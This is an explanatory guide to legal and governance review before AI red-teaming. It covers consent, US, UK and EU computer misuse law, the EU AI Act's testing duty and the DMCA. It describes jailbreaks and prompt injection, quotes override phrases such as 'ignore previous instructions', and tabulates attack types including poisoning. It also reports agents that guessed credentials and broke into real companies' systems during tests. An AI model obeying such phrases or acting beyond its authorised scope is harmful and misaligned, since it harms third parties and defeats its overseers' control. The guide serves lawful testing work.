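# Legal and governance review before AI red-teaming

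## What is AI red-teaming, and why review it before it starts?

AI red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system to find harmful, insecure or unlawful behaviour. The tester acts as an attacker, a malicious user or a careless one, and tries to make the system do what its makers meant to prevent. This can be as simple as typing questions into a chatbot. It can also involve sending thousands of automated prompts, or setting an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or visiting websites, to complete a task) to work inside a copy of a company's network.

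According to the law firm CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, the name dates from the Cold War, when the US military trained against simulated Soviet attacks and called the attacking team red and its own team blue. Companies later adopted the practice for cybersecurity, where a red team has permission to imitate an attack on an organisation's defences. AI researchers then broadened the term. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses it for tests that look for a broader set of flaws than security testers do, and that outsiders may run with or without the company's explicit consent.

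Ordinary penetration testing has a narrower aim than AI red-teaming. A penetration tester tries to get into a computer system, for example through a weak password or an unpatched server. An AI red-teamer may succeed without breaking into anything. The finding may be a paragraph of dangerous instructions, private data that the model memorised in training, or a purchase that an agent should never have made. CMS also counts output that infringes copyright or breaches data protection law. Longpre and colleagues list discoveries such as safeguards that fail when the user writes in a less common language, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service.

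The legal questions in a penetration test centre on who owns the system and whether the owner agreed to the test. In an AI red-team test, the output can itself be a legal problem, even when nobody disputes the access. The tester also cannot predict the output exactly, because generative systems are probabilistic and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Whoever approves the test is therefore approving a range of possible outputs. *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes thorough testing as repetitive and costly because of this variability.

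### Four arrangements

Who owes what to whom depends largely on the relationship between the tester and the system.

In a developer's own test, the organisation that built the model tests it with its own staff, and only the developer and its employees have agreed to anything. The test may still involve third parties, meaning anyone who has not agreed to it but whose systems, data or person it may affect. Google provided an example on 18 September 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, during a cybersecurity test, one of Google's Gemini models found information online, guessed credentials and got into the systems of three real companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents.

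A deployer, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, tests a product built on someone else's model. The deployer controls the product, but the developer controls the model and sets the terms of its use. The test may also affect customers and suppliers. Deployers often assume the developer has already done the testing. DLA Piper found that companies that modify a bought-in model tend to rely on its original guardrails without checking whether they still work. Data science teams often told the firm that a change had not "touched" the guardrails, but testing then showed that the model's behaviour had shifted. In CMS's view, a company that connects a model to its own documents, so that the model can look up answers in them, is responsible for all red-teaming of the combined product, and the model's developer may disclaim liability for the product's output.

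In a contracted evaluation, a developer or deployer brings in an outside evaluator, such as a security firm, a university group or a non-profit. The parties are the client, the evaluator and the individuals who do the work. If the client is a deployer, the developer is also a party, because the deployer may not be able to give permission on the developer's behalf. Longpre and colleagues caution that a company that picks its own evaluators creates a conflict of interest.

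In an uninvited test, an academic, journalist or hobbyist probes a public product and may publish the result. The only agreement, if there is one, is the standard terms that every user accepts. Longpre and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. Company policies have changed since then, but uninvited testers are still in a different legal position from other testers because nobody has promised not to object.

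A tester can move from one arrangement to another without noticing. A contractor who keeps probing after the contract ends becomes an uninvited tester. So does a deployer's employee who finds a flaw in the company's chatbot and then attacks the developer's servers to see how far the flaw extends.

### What a pre-test review decides

A pre-test review is a legal and governance check that ends in a decision to allow, change or refuse a planned test. Reviewers assess whether the institution can lawfully and responsibly run the test as proposed. They do not assess whether the AI system behaves badly, which is the purpose of the test itself.

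The bank with the chatbot illustrates all three outcomes. Its testers want to see whether the chatbot gives reckless investment advice, and the reviewers allow that test as planned. The testers also want to try to get the chatbot to reveal other customers' account details. The reviewers change this plan so that the test runs on a separate copy filled with invented accounts. Finally, the testers propose giving an agent live internet access to see whether it can break into the systems of the bank's payment supplier. The reviewers refuse because the supplier has not agreed.

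Several kinds of staff usually have something to contribute:

- Legal staff check who can give permission, which material the law forbids and what the contracts say.
- Privacy staff look at whose personal data might turn up in prompts, outputs and the test log (the stored record of prompts, outputs, actions and notes).
- Security staff judge whether the test environment will contain the system, and who can stop the test.
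- Research ethics staff take part when the test involves human participants or could affect people outside it.
- Human resources staff consider the testers themselves, who may spend weeks reading violent or sexual material.
- Records staff settle what the institution keeps, where and for how long.

In a small organisation, two or three people may cover all of this. A low-risk test can go ahead without a committee, as long as someone has asked each question.

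One reason to involve these people is that technical teams cannot see every legal risk. DLA Piper argues that legal risk often comes from the setting in which a system operates, so a system can work exactly as designed and still expose the organisation. The firm also describes business units that keep lawyers out until a project has momentum, hoping to "beg forgiveness rather than ask permission". In its experience, problems then tend to surface at the last moment, delay the release and cost more to fix. These claims deserve some caution because DLA Piper sells legal red-teaming and reports impressions from client work, without counts. The firm is writing about review before a product launch, but its argument about timing is, if anything, stronger for a test, because a test can break the law in its first minute, whereas an unlaunched product has usually not hurt anyone yet.

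### Why the review comes first

An institution can later complete a thin record, rewrite a vague contract for the next round or send a tester on a missed training course, but some breaches cannot be undone. Authorisation is permission from someone legally entitled to give it, covering stated systems, methods and dates. If a tester enters a system without it, the owner may forgive the intrusion later, but under computer misuse law, what matters is whether the tester had permission at the time. Where the law forbids making a certain kind of image, deleting the image does not undo the making of it. Personal data that an agent has copied out of a stranger's database has already left the stranger's control.

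Good intentions and technical skill do not prevent this kind of accident. Google's testers were running a planned exercise at one of the best-resourced laboratories in the world. According to Soares, the model guessed credentials for real companies as though the companies were part of the exercise. Before a test like this, reviewers can ask whether the agent can reach the open internet and what separates a target inside the exercise from a real company with a similar name.

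The timing of the review can also affect who gets to read the results. Legal privilege is the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers, or material prepared for litigation, from courts and opponents. CMS, using Slovenian law as its example, expects a court to ask whether the testing was part of preparing legal advice. No Slovenian court has decided such a case yet, and CMS does not guarantee that privilege would apply. But if the purpose of the test matters, the institution has to decide on that purpose before testing begins, as CMS advises companies to do.

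### The duty to test

Some developers cannot lawfully refuse every risky test, because Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing. A provider under the Act is roughly the developer, meaning the organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that comes with the most capable models. CMS explains that the Act presumes a model is this capable when its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that the Commission can also designate a model itself.

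Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also assess and reduce those risks more generally, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and protect the model against cyberattack. The article sets no minimum number of tests. Until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, a provider may show compliance by following an approved code of practice. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

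The Act's preamble explains in Recital 114 (reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm) that models should be evaluated, particularly before they first reach the market, and that the testing may be internal or independent and external. A developer can therefore meet the duty with its own staff, a contracted evaluator or both.

The obligations in Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models that were on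 the market before 2 August 2025, the Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in the summer, left the duty in place. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent legal information site, the regulation postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months but rolled back nothing already in force.

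The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Soares reports that one subject was how providers allow independent external testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson called the Act "fully enforced" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

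Those investigations depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing, which the Act leaves unclear. The Commission told Soares that the obligations apply from the start of a model's main training run until the provider retires it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market, and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises hard questions of interpretation. Parts of the Act support each reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but recital 114 calls for testing before that point, and Article 55 refers to risks that stem from a model's development. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter. Until it does,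 a developer planning a pre-release test would be prudent to assume the Commission's reading, since the Commission enforces these obligations.

Deployers' duties are less certain. CMS reads the Act to mean that a company offering the public a chatbot based on a very large model would technically take on the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests otherwise, stating that the Commission's guidelines let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. Those guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so CMS's reading looks too broad for most deployers.

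US federal guidance encourages testing but doesn't create a duty like Article 55. DLA Piper notes that AI risk frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, suggest red-teaming to find bad behaviour and stress-test safeguards. It also cites Justice Department guidance from September 2024, which tells prosecutors to consider whether a company under investigation had assessed and reduced the risks of the technology it uses. A company that never tested its technology would have a harder time showing prosecutors that it had done this.

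### The limits on testing

Article 55 requires providers to test, but it does not exempt them from computer misuse law, privacy law or the criminal law on prohibited material. It also gives them no rights over anyone else's systems, and it gives no legal support to testers who are not acting for the provider.

A test that helps a developer comply with one law could break another. From December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The developer of an image generator now has a strong reason to check whether its product can make such images. The most direct check would be to ask the product for one, but if the product generates it, the tester could have committed a serious crime.

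## Whose permission is needed, and what must it say?

An image-generator test can be unlawful because of what the system produces. For most tests, though, the first question is whether the tester may use the system in this way at all. That depends on computer misuse law, the criminal and civil law against accessing or damaging computers without authorisation. Congress passed the main American statute in 1984, the UK Parliament passed the British one in 1990, and the European Union adopted its directive in 2013. Under all three, the same act can be criminal or lawful depending on whether someone entitled to agree to it has done so.

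### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Two parts of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) matter most to red-teamers. One is section 1030(a)(2)(C), which covers obtaining information. According to *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024), a person violates this section by getting information from a "protected computer" through deliberate access that was either "without authorization" or went further than the authorisation allowed.

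Some of these elements are easy to prove. Courts treat nearly every computer on the internet as protected, and viewing data on a screen probably counts as obtaining it. The person need only have intended to gain access, so a tester can meet the intent requirement even while trying to help the owner. Most disputes are therefore about authorisation, which Congress did not define. *Norms of Computer Trespass* (Kerr, 2016) quotes a federal appeals court that found the meaning "elusive".

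Section 1030(a)(5) is about harm. Paragraph (A) applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation, whether or not that person has an account on the system. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Courts have generally held that leaking a secret is not damage, since the data remains intact and usable, but slowing a system down can count as damage. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union*, a federal appeals court held that a union's barrage of messages had caused damage because it reduced a company's ability to send and receive calls and emails. Paragraphs (B) and (C) cover people who had no authorisation at all. Paragraph (B) applies if they recklessly caused damage, and paragraph (C) applies if they caused both damage and loss, even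 if they were not reckless.

Victims can also sue. The usual route requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the cost of responding to the incident, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and revenue lost while the service was down. A few days of work by an outside security firm could exceed that sum. A prosecutor, however, can bring a basic charge under section 1030(a)(2) without proving any loss.

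Albert and colleagues suggest that a developer's clean-up costs alone might support a claim under paragraph (C), which they read as covering damage "or" loss. But the statute requires "damage and loss", so a test that only extracted information should fall outside that paragraph too.

### What *Van Buren* settled and left open

Until 2021, American courts disagreed about whether misusing a valid login violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted four federal appeals courts that treated access for an improper purpose, such as one that broke the terms of service, as a violation. Three others found a violation only if the user got around a technical barrier, so the same test could be lawful in California and a federal crime in Texas.

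*Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police officer who used his own login to search a police database for information he planned to sell. The Supreme Court ruled for the officer by six votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, according to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, a user either may or may not enter a given part of a system, and a bad motive does not turn permitted entry into hacking. A user exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of the computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are closed to that user.

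This helped testers with ordinary accounts, but it left two questions open. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that the Court did not decide that only technical barriers count as gates, so an owner can still argue that a written prohibition closes one. The Court also did not explain how to divide a complicated system into areas. It had in mind a personal computer with folders, and language models have no obvious equivalent.

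### Is it hacking to make a model ignore its instructions?

A deployer normally adds a "system prompt" to each user's message, a set of hidden instructions about how the model should behave. Filters may check the incoming message and the outgoing answer. A prompt injection is text written to make the model disregard the system prompt. The standard example begins "ignore previous instructions" and then asks for something the deployer has forbidden.

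In February 2024, OpenAI told a federal court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use, as Albert and colleagues recount. OpenAI was defending itself against a copyright claim, and the court did not have to decide whether the newspaper had violated the CFAA.

A tester who has no right to use a system, but gets past its login page and extracts information with a prompt, has accessed a protected computer without authorisation. Albert and colleagues conclude that good intentions would not help. The case is less clear when the tester has a valid account on a public chatbot.

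They think a reasonable case for liability exists even then. The box where the user types could be one area of the system, and the hidden instructions and the model could be others. On that view, a prompt that draws out the hidden instructions obtains information from an area that is off limits to the user. Researchers also compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Kerr has argued that SQL injection is illegal under the CFAA.

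Other passages in *Van Buren* support the opposite reading, because they describe exceeding access as entering a forbidden area. A tester who types into a permitted text box has not entered one. Albert and colleagues compare this tester to a thief who stands outside a closed door and fools someone inside into revealing a secret. That may break other laws, but people who trick information out of others are rarely liable under the CFAA. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes more firmly that, after *Van Buren*, a person violates the CFAA only by hacking into something closed to them, not by misusing a site they may lawfully visit.

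The second view is more convincing when the prompt only gets the model to write something it would normally refuse to write, because the model composes the answer on request and there is no stored copy behind a gate. The first view is stronger when the chatbot is connected to stored records and the prompt makes it fetch another customer's file, since a database closed to the user is one of the Court's own examples. In February 2025, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* still described the CFAA's application to attacks on AI as "a significant open question", so a reviewer should check for newer rulings before relying on either view.

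The type of attack matters as well. Siva Kumar and colleagues worked through the main ones for a tester who is a legitimate user of a paid image-recognition service. They wrote before *Van Buren* but expected the Court to prefer the narrow reading of section 1030(a)(2), which it largely did. Their conclusions on that reading were:

| Attack | What the tester does | Violates 1030(a)(2)? | Violates 1030(a)(5)(A)? |
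|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gets the answer wrong | No | No |
| Model inversion, membership inference | Works out facts about private training data from the answers | No | No |
| Model stealing | Builds a copy of the model from its answers | No | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task its maker did not intend | No | Yes |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data used to retrain the model | No | Yes |
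| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model before others download it | Yes | Possibly |
| Software exploit | Attacks flaws in the software under the model | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" for reprogramming seems hasty for most prompt injections. If the model behaves oddly in one tester's conversation and normally in everyone else's, it is hard to see what the tester has impaired. The 2024 paper, by three of the same four authors, gives more weight to whether the effect lasts or reaches other users. By that measure, a prompt that corrupts a chatbot's long-term memory, spreads false answers to other customers or knocks the service offline could count as damage. After *Pulte Homes*, volume alone could be a problem, so a review should check both the number and the content of the automated prompts the testers plan to send.

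In an indirect prompt injection, the tester hides an instruction in a web page or email for a model to read. The person who triggers the attack may be an innocent user who asked a chatbot to summarise the page. This makes it harder to prove that the tester intentionally accessed anything, although Albert and colleagues consider it arguable, on a theory they call novel, that the user is simply the tester's tool.

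A tester might also invoke the First Amendment, since a prompt in plain English looks more like speech than a computer virus does. There is little precedent for this defense. In 2008 the Boston transit authority tried to stop students from giving a conference talk about riding the subway for free, arguing that the talk would "transmit" harmful information under section 1030(a)(5)(A). The judge doubted this reading at a hearing, but the case settled without an opinion. Albert and colleagues expect that a CFAA claim based on the words "Ignore your instructions" would probably fail on constitutional grounds, but they acknowledge that such challenges to the CFAA have rarely succeeded. No reviewer should therefore approve a test because of this argument alone.

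### The United Kingdom

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is easier to apply to a prompt than the CFAA, and less favourable to testers. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. "Access" includes running a program and having data displayed. Sending a prompt to a chatbot does both, so a British court would not need to divide the model into areas before finding that access had taken place.

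The legal argument would be about consent. Under section 17 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised when the person has no right to control "access of the kind in question" and nobody who holds that right has agreed to it. Consent to one kind of access therefore doesn't extend to every other kind. The operator of a public chatbot plainly agrees that visitors may ask it questions, but it could say that it never agreed to display its hidden instructions or another customer's records. British case law supports the operator. *Avoiding the Internet of Insecure Industrial Things* (2018) explains that someone who knowingly opens forbidden data cannot rely on having had permission to see other data of the same kind.

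Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, even temporarily, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Recklessness is enough, whereas section 1030(a)(5)(A) of the CFAA requires the damage to be intentional. A tester who sends a flood of prompts, knowing that it is unauthorised and might slow the service, could be guilty without wanting to slow it.

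Section 3A also makes it an offence to supply an "article", including any data in electronic form, believing that someone is likely to use it to commit one of the other offences. A file of working attack prompts is data in electronic form, so testers should consider who will receive it.

The Act also applies across borders. A tester can be prosecuted in England if either the tester or the attacked server is in London, even if the other is in Ohio.

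A careful tester's main protection is that sections 1 and 3 both require knowledge that the access or act was unauthorised. A tester who honestly relied on a signed permission has a good answer to a charge under either section, even if the signer had no power to give it. In May 2026 ministers planned to reform the Act through a National Security Bill, Computer Weekly reported. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposed defence covered only scanning for known vulnerabilities, which would leave most AI red-teaming dependent on consent.

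### The European Union

*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires every EU member state except Denmark to criminalise certain attacks on information systems. Under Article 3, states must punish intentional access "without right" to all or part of a system, at least where the offender infringed a security measure and the case is not minor. Conduct is "without right" if the owner, or another right holder of the system "or of part of it", has not authorised it, or if national law does not permit it.

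Whether a prompt injection meets this test depends on whether a system prompt or content filter counts as a "security measure", a term the Directive does not define. A filter that stops one customer from seeing another's account looks like a security measure, but an instruction to keep the conversation polite does not.

Recital 17, in the Directive's preamble, is more favourable to testers than anything in the American or British statutes. It excludes liability where a person lacks criminal intent, such as when they do not know that the access was unauthorised or when a company has assigned them to test its security. Under the recital, breaking the terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that breach is the only reason the access was unauthorised.

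Testers cannot rely on the recital alone, because prosecutors apply national criminal law and the Directive only sets minimum rules. In its report on how states had implemented the Directive, the European Commission found that only Cyprus and Gibraltar (then covered through the UK) had legislated for every aspect of the Directive's definitions. For example, testers whose work touches systems in Germany and Spain need to check both German and Spanish law.

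### One chatbot, four owners

The bank from the previous section wants to test its customer-service chatbot. Four organizations own parts of the system, and each can consent only to tests of its own part. The bank wrote the chatbot's hidden instructions and controls the customer accounts. The chatbot runs on servers rented from a cloud host and sends each message to a model on the model developer's machines. It can also ask a payment supplier to look up or cancel a payment.

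Under the British definitions, one signature may not be enough. For the access offence, consent must come from someone entitled to control that kind of access to the program or data. For the impairment offence, it must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done. The bank may control its customer data while the host is responsible for the machine that stores it. The words "or of part of it" in the Directive raise the same issue. In the United States, courts generally read "without authorization" as without permission, and the bank cannot give permission for the developer's servers.

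What each owner has to approve depends on the step:

| Planned step | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Ask for reckless investment advice through a test account | The bank, and the developer if its terms restrict adversarial prompts |
| Make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions | The bank, and the developer on the same condition |
| Send 50,000 automated prompts overnight | The bank, the developer and the host, since the load falls on all of them |
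| Break out of the chatbot software into the server beneath | The bank for its rented server, and the host for anything it shares with other clients |
| Trick the chatbot into cancelling a payment | The bank and the payment supplier |

Published rules or contract terms can sometimes replace some of the four signed letters. Large cloud hosts publish standing rules that let customers test the systems they rent, but usually ban methods such as denial-of-service attacks. A developer may give a similar permission in its terms of service or in the bank's contract. The reviewers need to read the current version, check that it covers the planned method and keep a dated copy. A standing permission may cover only the bank's own staff. The British statute refers to consent to access "by him", meaning the person who gains access, so an outside evaluator should check that the permission covers outside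 evaluators.

If an owner refuses or does not reply, the bank can often take that owner out of the test. For example, it can replace the payment supplier with a dummy service that accepts fake cancellations. If the developer has released the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), the testers can run a copy on the bank's own machines instead of using the developer's servers. This is the safest arrangement under American law because, according to a legal guide quoted in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, research that only accesses the researcher's own devices does not violate the CFAA. However, a dummy service will not show how the real supplier handles a forged request. If the bank most wants to know that, it has to ask the supplier for permission.

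Permission to test the planned targets does not cover other systems the agent finds on its own. Who is responsible for an unplanned break-in by the agent is a separate question.

### What the authorisation must contain

None of these statutes prescribes a form for consent, and a spoken "go ahead" from the right person could be valid. It would be hard to prove two years later, when that person has left and the owner's lawyers are asking who allowed the test. A written authorisation also shows what the tester believed at the time, which matters wherever guilt depends on knowledge. For the bank's chatbot, it should state:

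- Signatory and authority: who is signing, for which organisation, and where their power to do so comes from, such as a board delegation or a contract clause. The manager in charge of the chatbot may have no authority over the customer database.
- Systems: the exact web addresses, servers, model version and connected services. "The chatbot" is too vague, since it could mean the web page or everything behind it.
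- Accounts: the logins the testers will use, the named people who may use them, and what each login is allowed to see. Invented customers should be marked as such.
- Methods: the kinds of attack allowed, with limits on volume. Permission to try prompt injection is not permission to exploit the server software.
- Dates: the start and end, with times and a time zone. A test that overruns needs a new signature before it continues.
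- Exclusions: whatever the testers must leave alone even if they could reach it, such as real customers' records, the live payment system and the host's other clients.
- Stop conditions: the events that end the test at once, for example if real personal data appears, the service slows for customers or an agent contacts an unlisted address.
- Contacts: a person at each of the four owners who can answer at any hour of the test, and who has the power to halt it.

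The permissions from the developer, the host and the supplier belong in an annex, where a tester can compare them with the bank's own permission. If they conflict, the narrowest one applies to the step it covers. For example, if the bank allows 50,000 prompts a night but the developer's terms cap automated traffic at 10,000, the testers may send only 10,000.

Plans often change during a test, when one finding suggests another. If a new step involves a different system or method, the testers should get a written amendment before they take it, because approval afterwards comes too late. An email from the original signatory is enough if it identifies the change.

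### Where consent is not enough

Some countries and industries regulate testing even when every owner has agreed. Since April 2022, Part 5 of Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 has required anyone in the business of providing penetration testing to others there to hold a licence from the Cyber Security Agency. This includes foreign firms that serve the Singapore market. Unlicensed providers can face a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Organisations that test their own systems with their own staff do not need a licence.

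The Act defines penetration testing as assessing a computer's security by searching for vulnerabilities in its defences and compromising them. This probably covers an evaluator hired to make a chatbot open other customers' files, but probably not one hired to see whether it gives racist answers. An institution that brings in an outside evaluator for Singapore should establish whether the work counts as penetration testing before it signs the contract, because a client's consent cannot replace a licence.

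In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Supervisors select the more important firms for "threat-led penetration testing", in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers against live systems. A selected firm must run such a test at least every three years, unless its supervisor sets a different interval, and the supervisor must approve the scope. If a bank's chatbot supports a critical or important function, such as payments, the test could include it. The bank's other AI red-teaming does not have to follow this procedure.

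DORA also regulates who may do the testing. Testers must have proven expertise, be accredited or follow a formal code of conduct, and carry professional indemnity insurance. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the supervisor approves, but must use external testers for every third test.

If a test covers a supplier's systems, the firm must secure the supplier's participation and remains fully responsible for complying with the regulation. DORA makes this easier by requiring that contracts for critical or important functions oblige technology suppliers to cooperate in these tests. If a test could harm a supplier's other customers, the supplier and the financial firms may agree in writing to a pooled test, in which an external tester examines the shared service for several firms at once.

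## May outsiders test a model without an invitation?

An academic who tries to jailbreak a public chatbot from an ordinary account has none of the signed permissions that the bank collected. After *Van Buren*, writing an adversarial prompt is probably not in itself a computer crime in the United States. The academic still faces the contract with the developer, the developer's power to close the account, and a copyright statute against breaking digital locks.

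### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all restrict jailbreaking in theirs. The three companies differ mainly in how a researcher can get an exception.

Since May 2024, Google has treated jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection as abuse under its terms, except within its own safety and bug-testing programmes. Its separate policy on generative AI allows exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, at Google's discretion. In October 2025, Google launched a bug bounty for AI products, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws but excludes ordinary jailbreaks.

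At the end of 2025, OpenAI's terms forbade users to bypass its safety measures, with no general exception for research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI instead commissions work from a network of vetted outsiders and decides who gets each job, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse.

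Anthropic's usage policy bans jailbreaks meant to produce harmful output unless the company has approved them beforehand. Its bug bounty policy, published on 7 May 2026, covers reports about its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, and Anthropic asks people to email those to a different address. The company promises not to sue over research that follows the bug bounty policy, so a person who emails in a jailbreak cannot be sure of protection. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes another route, a programme that offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak" (one that works consistently across many topics) on an unreleased system. It was open to earlier participants and to people who applied.

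All three companies therefore permit some adversarial testing, but mostly by people they have chosen or on subjects they have listed.

The main risk for somebody who breaks these terms is losing their account, not being sued. A developer that sued would normally have to prove a loss to recover much money, and a few hundred prompts cost it very little. Closing the account is quicker and doesn't require going to court. Researchers had lost accounts this way by 2024, although MIT Media Lab's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* quoted critics who accepted that companies wrote the terms to deter malicious users.

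A suspended tester may lose stored conversations and can no longer check whether the developer has fixed the flaw. If a laboratory shares one account, a suspension also stops its other projects. Testers can limit the damage by using a separate account in their own names and exporting results every day. They should not open a new account to get around a ban, because that looks like evasion and may make the copyright statute apply.

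### Breaking digital locks: section 1201

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US statute from 1998, forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if they copy nothing. Congress was thinking of things like encrypted DVDs, but the software behind a chatbot is also a copyrighted work, and a login page, a usage limit or possibly a safety filter could count as such a measure.

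Section 1201 applies more clearly to some tests than to others. A tester who gets past a login or an account ban has arguably bypassed a control on access to the program. A tester who persuades a chatbot to write something offensive already had access to the service and has not reached the developer's code, so it is hard to identify a copyrighted work that the chatbot's filter protected. Extracting hidden instructions, or a novel that the model memorised in training, is a closer case because both may be copyrighted text. During the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), officials asked supporters of an exemption for AI research what they would be circumventing and how.

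The copyright owner can claim statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving a loss. In the worst case, a court would count every prompt as a separate act, and 10,000 automated prompts would cost at least $2 million, but a court might well count differently. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so the risk is remote for most academics but not for a security firm looking for customers.

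Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explained in its rule that the Register recommends an exemption only when a "preponderance of the evidence" supports it, meaning that the conditions are more likely met than not. An exemption allows circumvention but does not lift the DMCA's separate ban on distributing circumvention tools, so a tester who publishes working attack software needs separate advice.

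The existing exemption for good-faith security research covers a tester who runs software on a lawfully acquired device, but a tester who works on somebody else's computer needs the operator's authorisation. An uninvited tester lacks that authorisation, so the exemption doesn't cover them when a model runs only on the developer's servers.

### The 2024 request and its refusal

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would cover generative AI. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), he wanted researchers to be allowed to bypass access controls to study built-in biases, and to share their findings and techniques. The request grew to include "trustworthiness" research in general, which Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* describes as research on harmful or undesirable output,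 such as biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing material.

Supporters of an exemption argued that fear of section 1201 was keeping people from useful work. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which lobbies for legal protection of security research, took the many signatures on an open letter on the subject as a sign of broad concern and of a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, also backed an exemption.

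Groups representing copyright owners opposed the request. It failed because Shira Perlmutter, the Register, concluded that the harms supporters described came from "third-party control of online platforms", as Law360 quotes her, and not from section 1201. She accepted that research on trustworthy AI mattered, but suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Ritti (2024), in *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*, quotes the Office as calling section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these rulemakings, had made a different recommendation. The Librarian adopted the Register's advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*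 (2024).

Perlmutter was right that an exemption from section 1201 could not have restored any suspended accounts. Her reasoning is weaker as an answer to researchers who face several legal risks and would be safer with one fewer. But the rulemaking deals only with harm that section 1201 itself causes, and the supporters' best examples were of harm with other causes. The refusal also did not settle whether a jailbreak violates section 1201.

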